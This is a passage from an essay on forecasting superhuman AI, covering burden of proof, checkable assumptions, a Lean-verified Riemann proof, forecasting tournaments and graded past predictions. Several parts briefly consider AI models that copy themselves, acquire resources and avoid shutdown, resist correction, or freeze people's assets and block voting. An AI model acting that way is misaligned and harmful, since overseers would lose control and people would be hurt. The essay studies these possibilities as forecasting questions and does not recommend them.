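Thorstad says people who predict an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof because their claim is extraordinary. How extraordinary it seems depends on what we compare it with. Very few quantities have grown at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. But the world economy's growth did accelerate, from much less than 1% a year for most of recorded history to around 3% a year in the twentieth century, a rate that would have seemed extraordinary to anyone in 1700. Yudkowsky accepts arguments from similar cases only if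 there is just one defensible group of cases to use and the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. Superhuman AI fails both conditions, so history doesn't provide a neutral starting probability.

A confident denial needs evidence as well. Anyone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 2% should be able to explain why it isn't 20%. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. He says that nobody knows how to build it or even whether it is possible, and that it is many key innovations away. Not knowing whether something is possible is a reason for doubt, but not a basis for estimating how many innovations are missing. Newport also dismisses self-improvement as an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, but its age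 is not evidence against it.

Sceptics can avoid this problem by saying exactly what they doubt. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) points out that each of the main claims about imminent superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale. A sceptic might accept that AI will automate more and more of AI research but doubt that this will happen within a few years, or that the result will far surpass every human expert. The evidence is much better for the direction than for the speed.

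The burden of proof also changes when people have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero, as happened with an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The AI Futures Project fears that governments will treat such risks as if they were already known to be zero. It recalls that in early March 2020, some people dismissed forecasts of a COVID-19 pandemic because the forecasts assumed that the virus would spread in other countries as it had in China. If cases double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold during a month spent waiting for better evidence.

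Neither example supports ignoring a speculative risk. The astronomers kept measuring until they knew the asteroid would miss, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major aim. The two object to restrictions that rest on controversial beliefs, because a free society normally expects the state to justify limiting what people may do. Medicines follow the opposite rule, under which a company has to show a drug is safe before selling it. People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about which rule should apply to AI.

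## Which assumptions can be checked before superhuman AI exists

People who disagree about the burden of proof can still agree on what evidence to look for. A prediction about superhuman AI usually rests on several premises, and some of these are checkable assumptions, meaning that evidence available before such AI exists could support or undermine them. People may be able to test several of them this year, even if the prediction as a whole can't be falsified yet.

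*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates on a popular podcast, sorts the premises of disputes about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Evidence bears directly only on factual questions, such as whether AI research has sped up, and causal ones, such as whether AI caused the speed-up. People must agree on a definition of AGI before any measurement can settle whether a system qualifies, and no measurement can settle the moral question of whether the state should have to justify restricting a technology. The following table sorts factual and causal premises.

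| Premise | Evidence people can get beforehand | Can they check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is improving faster than it used to | Scores of successive models on the same tests | Now |
| AI does a growing share of AI research | Work records, and tests of AI working alone | Now |
| Returns to research are high enough for progress to keep speeding up | Returns so far, and experiments that vary labour and computing power | Partly |
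| What researchers learn from weaker systems also holds for stronger ones | Predictions about each new model, made before anyone tests it | Partly |
| A system far beyond people will have certain aims | Nothing direct, because no such system exists | Not beforehand |
| It will behave in a certain way once people can't stop it | Nothing direct, for the same reason | Not beforehand |

Some assumptions can be checked now but remain unsettled. Analyses of Anthropic's test scores disagree widely about the size of the speed-up, but scores from the next few models should narrow the range. The share of research that AI does depends on whether one counts tasks or time. If AI does 90 of the 100 tasks in a project, and the other ten used to take half of the researchers' time, its share is 90% by tasks and 50% by time.

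Returns to research are harder to check because past figures mix the effects of labour and computing power. A company could separate them experimentally by giving some teams twice as much AI labour for three months while keeping their computing power the same. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, those teams' output would rise by 23% if *a* is 0.3, 41% if it is 0.5 and 62% if it is 0.7. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold increase in labour depends heavily on *a*, so the experiment could settle much of the argument about it. But it would measure *a* only at today's level of automation, and the forecasts depend on its value after AI has taken over most of the work.

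Predictions of when superhuman AI will arrive depend mostly on the first four premises in the table, and predictions of how it will treat people depend heavily on the last two. Better measurements could therefore bring forecasters closer to agreement on dates but not on the consequences.

Assumptions can be hard to check for four reasons. The answer may come too late, humans may be unable to judge it, conditions may change when AI surpasses human level, or the people who have the evidence may keep it private.

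### When the answer comes too late

British cattle began catching mad cow disease in the 1980s, and ministers told the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably given ten people a fatal brain illness. That illness takes years to develop, so people had been eating infected beef for about a decade before anyone could know whether it harmed them.

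People might also learn too late how a superhuman AI would treat them. The most direct test is to give the AI enough power to get its way, and people might then be unable to stop it.

Whether an assumption can be checked in time depends on the pace of AI progress. If a government needs two years to pass and enforce a law, a warning three years before superhuman AI leaves a year to spare, but a warning one year before would come too late. Slower AI development would therefore allow more assumptions to be checked in time, even without better tests.

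### When no human can judge the answer

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper. Alpöge released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning.

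The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is about prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are up to any larger number. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the hypothesis puts a much tighter limit on how far the estimate can differ from the true count.

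The proof was about 17 million lines long. Someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half just to read it. Yet the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof the next day.

They could do this because the proof was formal. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check the proof without understanding why it works. Finding a proof can be far harder than checking it. The factors of the 129-digit number from *Scientific American* were also hard to find, but any computer can check them by multiplying them together.

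A computer's approval is not enough by itself. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had given four questions to ask about any AI-written proof, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), the Riemann proof passed on all four:

1. Is it a proof of the right statement? Lean checks the reasoning, so it will accept a perfect proof of the wrong theorem. Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that work before any proof existed, so nobody could have worded the statement to suit this one.
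2. Does all the code run? The check needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported that it worked, and the proof files they exported were identical.
3. Has anyone changed a definition or slipped in an extra assumption? The checkers restated the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, then compared the two versions with two independent tools.
4. Could a fault in Lean have let a false step through? Lean's core had contained such a fault before, which its developers repaired within four hours of its discovery. People therefore exported the whole proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and gave it to several checking programs written independently of Lean. One accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and another took a little over three.

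The first question already matters in practice. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), says that in about 38 of those 290 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the code had passed and didn't look at what it proved could still have wrongly concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been verified.

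The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepts it is "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes such results but wouldn't say he knew they were true until he had studied them and convinced himself. This fairly describes most people's position on the Riemann hypothesis. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers. But Lean's authority is unusually easy to test, since anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check with a program of their choice.

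Forecasts about society can't be checked the way formal proofs can. Suppose a superhuman AI offered a long argument that some plan would keep people safe for fifty years. Experts can read the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines and agree on what it means, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "safe". Steps such as "voters will accept this" would also be probable at best, because they don't follow from anything by a rule of logic. A proof can run to millions of steps because a valid step adds no doubt. But if the AI's argument had a hundred steps, and each had a 99% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument would have only a 37% chance of holding.

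Formal proof can help with some narrower questions about AI. If people can say exactly what a program must never do, such as let a cash machine pay out more than the withdrawal limit, they may be able to prove that it never will. The aims and conduct of a superhuman system are hard to check largely because nobody can yet describe good conduct that exactly.

### When conditions change at the threshold

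Someone who had never seen ice could study water at 20, 10 and 1 degrees Celsius without learning that it turns solid at zero. The measurements would all be correct, but taking more at the same temperatures wouldn't help.

Two of the premises in the table might fail in this way. Returns to research could change when AI no longer needs people for the last part of the work, because that part may have been slowing down the rest. A system's conduct could change when it becomes able to resist correction, as Yudkowsky fears.

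Testing one model after another gives limited protection. Suppose ten models in a row behave well in a certain kind of situation. If each model had a 26% chance of behaving badly, independently of the others, a run of ten good ones would still happen about one time in twenty. The calculation also assumes that the eleventh model is like the first ten, and people don't know whether that is true if the eleventh crosses a threshold.

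A theory can help predict changes that more measurements would not reveal. Someone who understood how water molecules attract one another would have reason to expect a change as the molecules slowed down, and might look for it near the freezing point. The equivalent for AI would be understanding how a model comes to have its aims well enough to predict what the next model will do before anyone runs it. A theory that passed several such tests would deserve some trust beyond the range where it was tested, though never as much as within it.

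### When the evidence is private

Most of the evidence that METR found most informative about AI research at Anthropic is redacted, whereas anyone could download the Riemann proof. Unlike the other obstacles, this one has nothing to do with superhuman AI. The evidence exists and people can understand it, so Anthropic could remove the obstacle by publishing it, although that might also help its rivals.

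One compromise is to let an outside investigator see the evidence, but the public then has to trust the investigator. A much older one is to commit to a claim publicly without revealing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv*, and two years later he revealed that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force". Nobody could learn the law from the anagram, but it prevented Hooke from changing his claim later.

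An AI company could do the same with its private forecasts by publishing a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that anyone could later check against the full document. This would stop the company from rewriting its forecasts after the event, but it wouldn't give outsiders any evidence in time to act on it.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI, mainly to search for checkable questions that mattered to both sides. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues chose sceptics who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety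 researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, with fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. (Nobody could settle the second part of that definition on time.)

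Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's beliefs. The organisers turned the best cruxes into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

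Neither side changed its estimates much. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because in a survey afterwards each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

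A larger tournament in 2022 also failed to bring the two sides much closer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but neither side changed its views much. Minds are hard to change on other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

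### What a good crux is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues measured a question by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from its answer. A typical concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 25%, and gave the event in the most informative question roughly a 20% chance of happening. If the event happened, the participant's estimate of catastrophe would fall to about 6.2%, and if it didn't, the estimate would rise to about 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, has to equal the original 25, because anyone who expected to end up at a different figure should already have adopted it. The estimate would move by 18.8 points one time in five and by 4.7 points otherwise, or about 7.5 points on average.

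An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would move the same person to 100% or 0%, an average of 37.5 points. The question therefore produces a fifth as much movement as the oracle, yet Rosenberg and colleagues give typical questions of this kind only about 5% of the oracle's value. Their measure is logarithmic. When an estimate moves from *p* to *q*, they count the information gained as

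q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and they average this over the possible answers. For fairly small moves, the result grows roughly with the square of the move. A fifth squared is 4%, which is close to the true figure.

Informative questions don't always bring people together. The best one for that purpose was whether METR, or an organisation like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues show how it would work for one pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

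| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into about 22%. At that probability, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point smaller than before, or a 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic measure. So the best crux anyone found would close about a twentieth of the disagreement on average. Blake and Yael would move closer together only if METR found nothing, and would move further apart if it found these abilities.

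Low estimates explain part of this. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would move to 1%, a tenfold increase, if METR reported these abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening. So a finding could change sceptics' minds a great deal even though they think it very unlikely.

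The answers might also mean different things to different people, because very different events could satisfy the same question. One sceptic pointed out that a model could have all three abilities "but only barely", and that such a finding would probably make people more careful. Someone already worried about AI might instead imagine a model that governments had tried and failed to switch off.

One question has apparently been answered already. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 an AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. An AI counted as responsible if people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. The median estimate was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics. Neither group expected the answer to change its view of the risk much. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe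 was 0.12% if an AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if none did, while the concerned group's was 20% if one did and 23.75% if none did. Both groups already expected powerful AI this century and disagreed about what it would do, so even a spectacular advance in capabilities would do little to resolve their disagreement.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters became much more worried by 2030, and the concerned group from whether at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk. An answer to either question would be useful as a sign that trusted people had seen something important, but the evidence would be whatever they had seen. If fewer than three of the safety researchers halved their estimates, the gap between the groups would widen, because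 the concerned group would become more worried while the median sceptic would not react to either result.

All these results come from 22 people, and most of the estimates took ten minutes each. There may be better questions that nobody thought of. Even good questions can be answered too late to be useful. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so a question that comes due at the end of 2030 might settle the argument three years too late.

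### Better questions, and a way to score the rest

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a more systematic search. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and asked each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate. They also asked what further events would matter if the first ones happened. The answers form a tree in which each branch has its own probability.

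McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the extinction risk. For comparison, they also judged the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular websites. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. If the two methods worked equally well, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in forty.

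The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It was worth 6.3% as much as an oracle, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites. Another question, with a 2030 deadline, was worth 3.6%. It would be settled if, for example, AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or kept at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

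These events would be informative because they would be disasters in their own right, so anyone who waits for them before acting would get reliable evidence only after the harm had occurred. Another weakness of the study is that its scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which they may misjudge. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as questions resolve from 2030 onward, whether the forecasters update as they said they would.

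Questions about 2100 are also hard because nobody can reward accurate answers soon enough to make forecasters try hard. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute dealt with this partly by using reciprocal scoring. Forecasters give their own estimate and also predict the median estimate of another group, and the organisers can score them on that prediction within weeks. If the members of the other group are careful, honest and well informed, the best way to predict their median may be to work out the right answer.

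But the method rewards forecasters for matching the other group's forecast, even when that forecast is wrong. Suppose the real chance of an event is 10%, but the other group settles on 1% because of a common mistake. A forecaster who sees the mistake and predicts 10% will score worse than one who shares it, so people with unusual knowledge have to leave it out of their predictions to score well.

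The choice of group also affects what a score measures. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. An expert who has to predict the superforecasters' median should answer close to 0.38%, whatever the expert believes. A good score then shows that the expert understands the superforecasters' view, but not which group is right. Researchers can test the method on questions with early answers by checking whether people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well. That result might not apply to superhuman AI, because the group whose forecasts are being predicted has no record on similar questions either.

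### Vinge's symptoms

In his 1998 replies, Vinge had suggested a less formal approach: comparing scenarios and asking what early symptoms would distinguish them. His main alternative to the singularity was a scenario in which "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" held and software barely improved however powerful computers became.

Vinge thought repeated failures of large software projects might be weak evidence for Murphy's Counterpoint, because he expected some such failures even on the way to a singularity. Suppose the chance of seeing them was 90% if the Counterpoint was true and 80% if a singularity was coming. Seeing them would then multiply the odds in favor of the Counterpoint by only 9/8. He thought it would be more useful to watch whether people turned from deterministic programming to non-deterministic, biological methods.

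This sign did appear when neural networks became dominant. A language model, for example, can give different answers to the same question. Vinge also expected people to accept such unpredictability in systems that lives depended on, if those systems were very large and complex. He pointed out that people had long trusted animals in this way. Driverless taxis that rely on neural networks now carry passengers in several cities.

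This forecast has merits, as Vinge published it in advance, it could have failed, and it favoured one named scenario over another. But it was loosely worded, because he gave no test for what counted as biological. Its success also supports only part of his view, since neural networks could have succeeded just as well in a world where AI stopped a little above the human level or where its effects were easy to foresee.

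According to him, another symptom of a developing singularity would be that the most effective research organisations have no crippling shortage of scientists and engineers. Anthropic's use of AI in its research looks like the beginning of this, although people there still do the work that AI can't.

The other symptom was lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving from one sector to another. Farming employed roughly four in ten American workers in 1900 and about one in fifty by 2000, and other work absorbed most of the difference. A rise in unemployment over a year or two could also be a recession, or a pause while people find new jobs. Economists would need many years of data to rule out these explanations, and if the forecasts for 2027 are right, superhuman AI would arrive first.

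## How earlier predictions turned out, and what short-term accuracy proves

People have been predicting dates for thinking machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Early forecasters mostly expected AI too soon. Forecasters in the 2020s have more often underestimated AI, at least in how well it would do on tests.

### The early dates

In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. If the conjecture counts as an important theorem, Simon was right about what computers would do, but both achievements took about four times as long as he had predicted. In 1965 he predicted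 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they still couldn't in 1985.

In 1950, Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool 30% of judges in a short typed conversation. Language models can now do this, two decades later than he expected. Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine, 1978 and then the end of the twentieth century, both passed without one.

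Vinge may still turn out to be right. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. It is hard to tell whether that prediction was wrong, because people can have the means to build something before they build it. He also expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. That window has four years left, and the forecasts for 2027 fall inside it.

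### Ninety-five dated predictions

Famous examples are a poor sample because people remember the forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection. Researchers at the institute now called MIRI had searched the literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

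The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But 34 of the 95 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. A date about twenty years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is near enough to make the work seem important but too far off for anyone to check soon. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

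The clustering suggests that many forecasters were not responding to evidence, but it doesn't show that the next such forecast will fail. Suppose someone has said "in twenty years" every year since 1950, and human-level AI arrives in 2030. The first sixty forecasts predicted dates that were too early, and the 2010 forecast was exactly right, although the forecaster knew no more in 2010 than before. We should expect a long run of failures from this habit whether human-level AI is close or centuries away.

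Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that the predictions of experts looked just like those of everyone else. It came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not divide people into experts and others at all. The column they had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Good, Moravec and several other people appeared in both groups. Both of the original researchers agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong divided the predictions again:

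| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". We can't tell from the table which group knows most, because people who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it, so their optimism may have come before their expertise. MIRI points out a related bias in the whole collection, since people who thought AI was close were more likely to publish a prediction. The failed predictions are therefore better evidence about the people who published them than about what researchers in general believed.

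Armstrong and Sotala also sorted predictions by what supported them. Some forecasters had a model of what causes progress, and others extended a trend without one, compared AI with past technologies, or gave a philosophical argument. Many relied only on their own authority. Good's 1962 essay is one example of a date based only on the forecaster's feelings. Armstrong and Sotala gave more credit to methods that make testable predictions along the way, and to experts who get quick feedback on their guesses. People who forecast human-level AI almost never get such feedback.

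Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning progress from steady work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well. Anyone who expects AI once computers reach a certain power is assuming that grind is enough, and they complain that few such forecasters argue for this. Their example of a problem that needs insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close, but that any estimate would need a very wide margin of error. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis fourteen years later, in November 2026.

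A second paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), applied this kind of analysis to the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, criticisms of AI by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Stephen Omohundro's paper on the drives an AI would have. These cases need different kinds of support. The Dartmouth organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer, and anyone could check this once the summer ended. Searle argued that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything, so observing a program's behaviour could not refute his claim.

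A prediction record can depend heavily on who grades it. Kurzweil's book contained well over a hundred predictions for 2009. Kurzweil judged 86% of them correct, while volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged fewer than half true or mostly true.

### When AI arrived ahead of forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters had tried to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction, also asked questions with early answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have been settled so far. Four were about how soon AI would reach a certain level on a test:

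| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasters usually grade such numbers with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no question it is

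(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84. If AI had failed to win gold, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, both nearly perfect.

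Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 8.6% expects a score of about 0.079 from reporting that figure and a worse score, 0.083, from reporting 2.3%. But the Brier score adds little extra penalty for having given a very small probability to something that happened. The experts thought gold nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet their scores differ by only about 0.12. A logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event given probability f happens, separates them more clearly, with 2.5 for the experts and 3.8 for the superforecasters.

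One bad score is weak evidence, but both groups' forecasts missed in the same direction on all four AI questions. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and the experts' a 1 in 500 chance. The questions weren't independent, because improvements in the same language models raised all four results. It is fairer to count the misses as one large mistake by each group about the pace of AI, with the superforecasters making the larger one.

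Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their mistake about AI. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

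Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Even the median of everyone's forecasts, which was much more accurate than most individual forecasts, did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, which favours such rules, so this doesn't prove that judgement is useless, but it does suggest that forecasters should have a good reason before they depart from a trend.

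Christiano and Yudkowsky had also given odds on the Olympiad, after a long argument about how suddenly AI would improve. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold in at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Using 8% and 16%, they agreed in advance how the result should affect their reputations. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If none did, the observer should favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1.

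In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard. According to the company's description, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Readers disagreed about whether this met every term of the bet, but Yudkowsky had clearly given the better forecast.

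Yudkowsky's victory was modest, because he too had thought a gold medal unlikely, at least on the 16% figure they used. One reader remarked that most people who worked in deep learning would have gone higher. Christiano warned that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so observers could reasonably change their minds less than the arithmetic implied. But he had also said that a gold medal would perhaps raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. The bet was more useful for tying a surprise about mathematics to a stated change in a larger forecast than for ranking the two men.

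AI researchers as a group have also moved their dates. Surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked them when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2061 in the first survey and 2060 in the second, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the third. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for the full automation of human occupations also moved, from 2164 to 2116. Many of these researchers probably had a vague impression of a distant event, and the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed it. Few can have had a detailed forecast that one year's evidence overturned.

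Forecasts in the 2020s have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey that asked people to forecast the coming year. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), respondents expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it scored 81%. They also expected the leading companies' combined revenue to be about half of what it was.

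The annual State of AI Report, written by investors, has graded 69 of its own predictions, most of them for the following twelve months, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Such a complete public record is rare, but it would be more informative if the predictions had included probabilities. A 48% hit rate is excellent for a forecaster who gave each event a 20% chance, but poor for one who gave each an 80% chance.

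### Two scenarios by the same forecaster

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next five years of AI year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he "got it all right", then lists some misses. Two events came sooner than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 instead of 2025. He also overestimated one of AI's effects on society, expecting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

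This praise comes from a friendly source, since the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario. That scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described AI companies automating coding and then research, and reaching superintelligence, all during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The title was therefore not a firm forecast, but the scenario contained enough numbers for anyone to compare it with events.

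Its authors published their first grades in early 2026. They calculated how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario, so that 100% would mean exactly on schedule, and arrived at an overall figure of about 65%. Some of the results were:

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
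| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on choices made by the graders, who were scoring their own predictions. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, and these were mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average over categories because they thought computing power was less informative about AI's abilities, and this made their record look worse. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the path their model implied, but at 66% when compared with the path they had published by mistake in a graph.

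According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), events in August were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The forecasters also had three methods of predicting when AI would be able to replace a company's software engineers, and they took the similar dates from all three as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecasts were robust. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led them to move their dates much earlier. Methods can agree because each is right or because they share an assumption, and here their agreement did little to show that the dates would hold.

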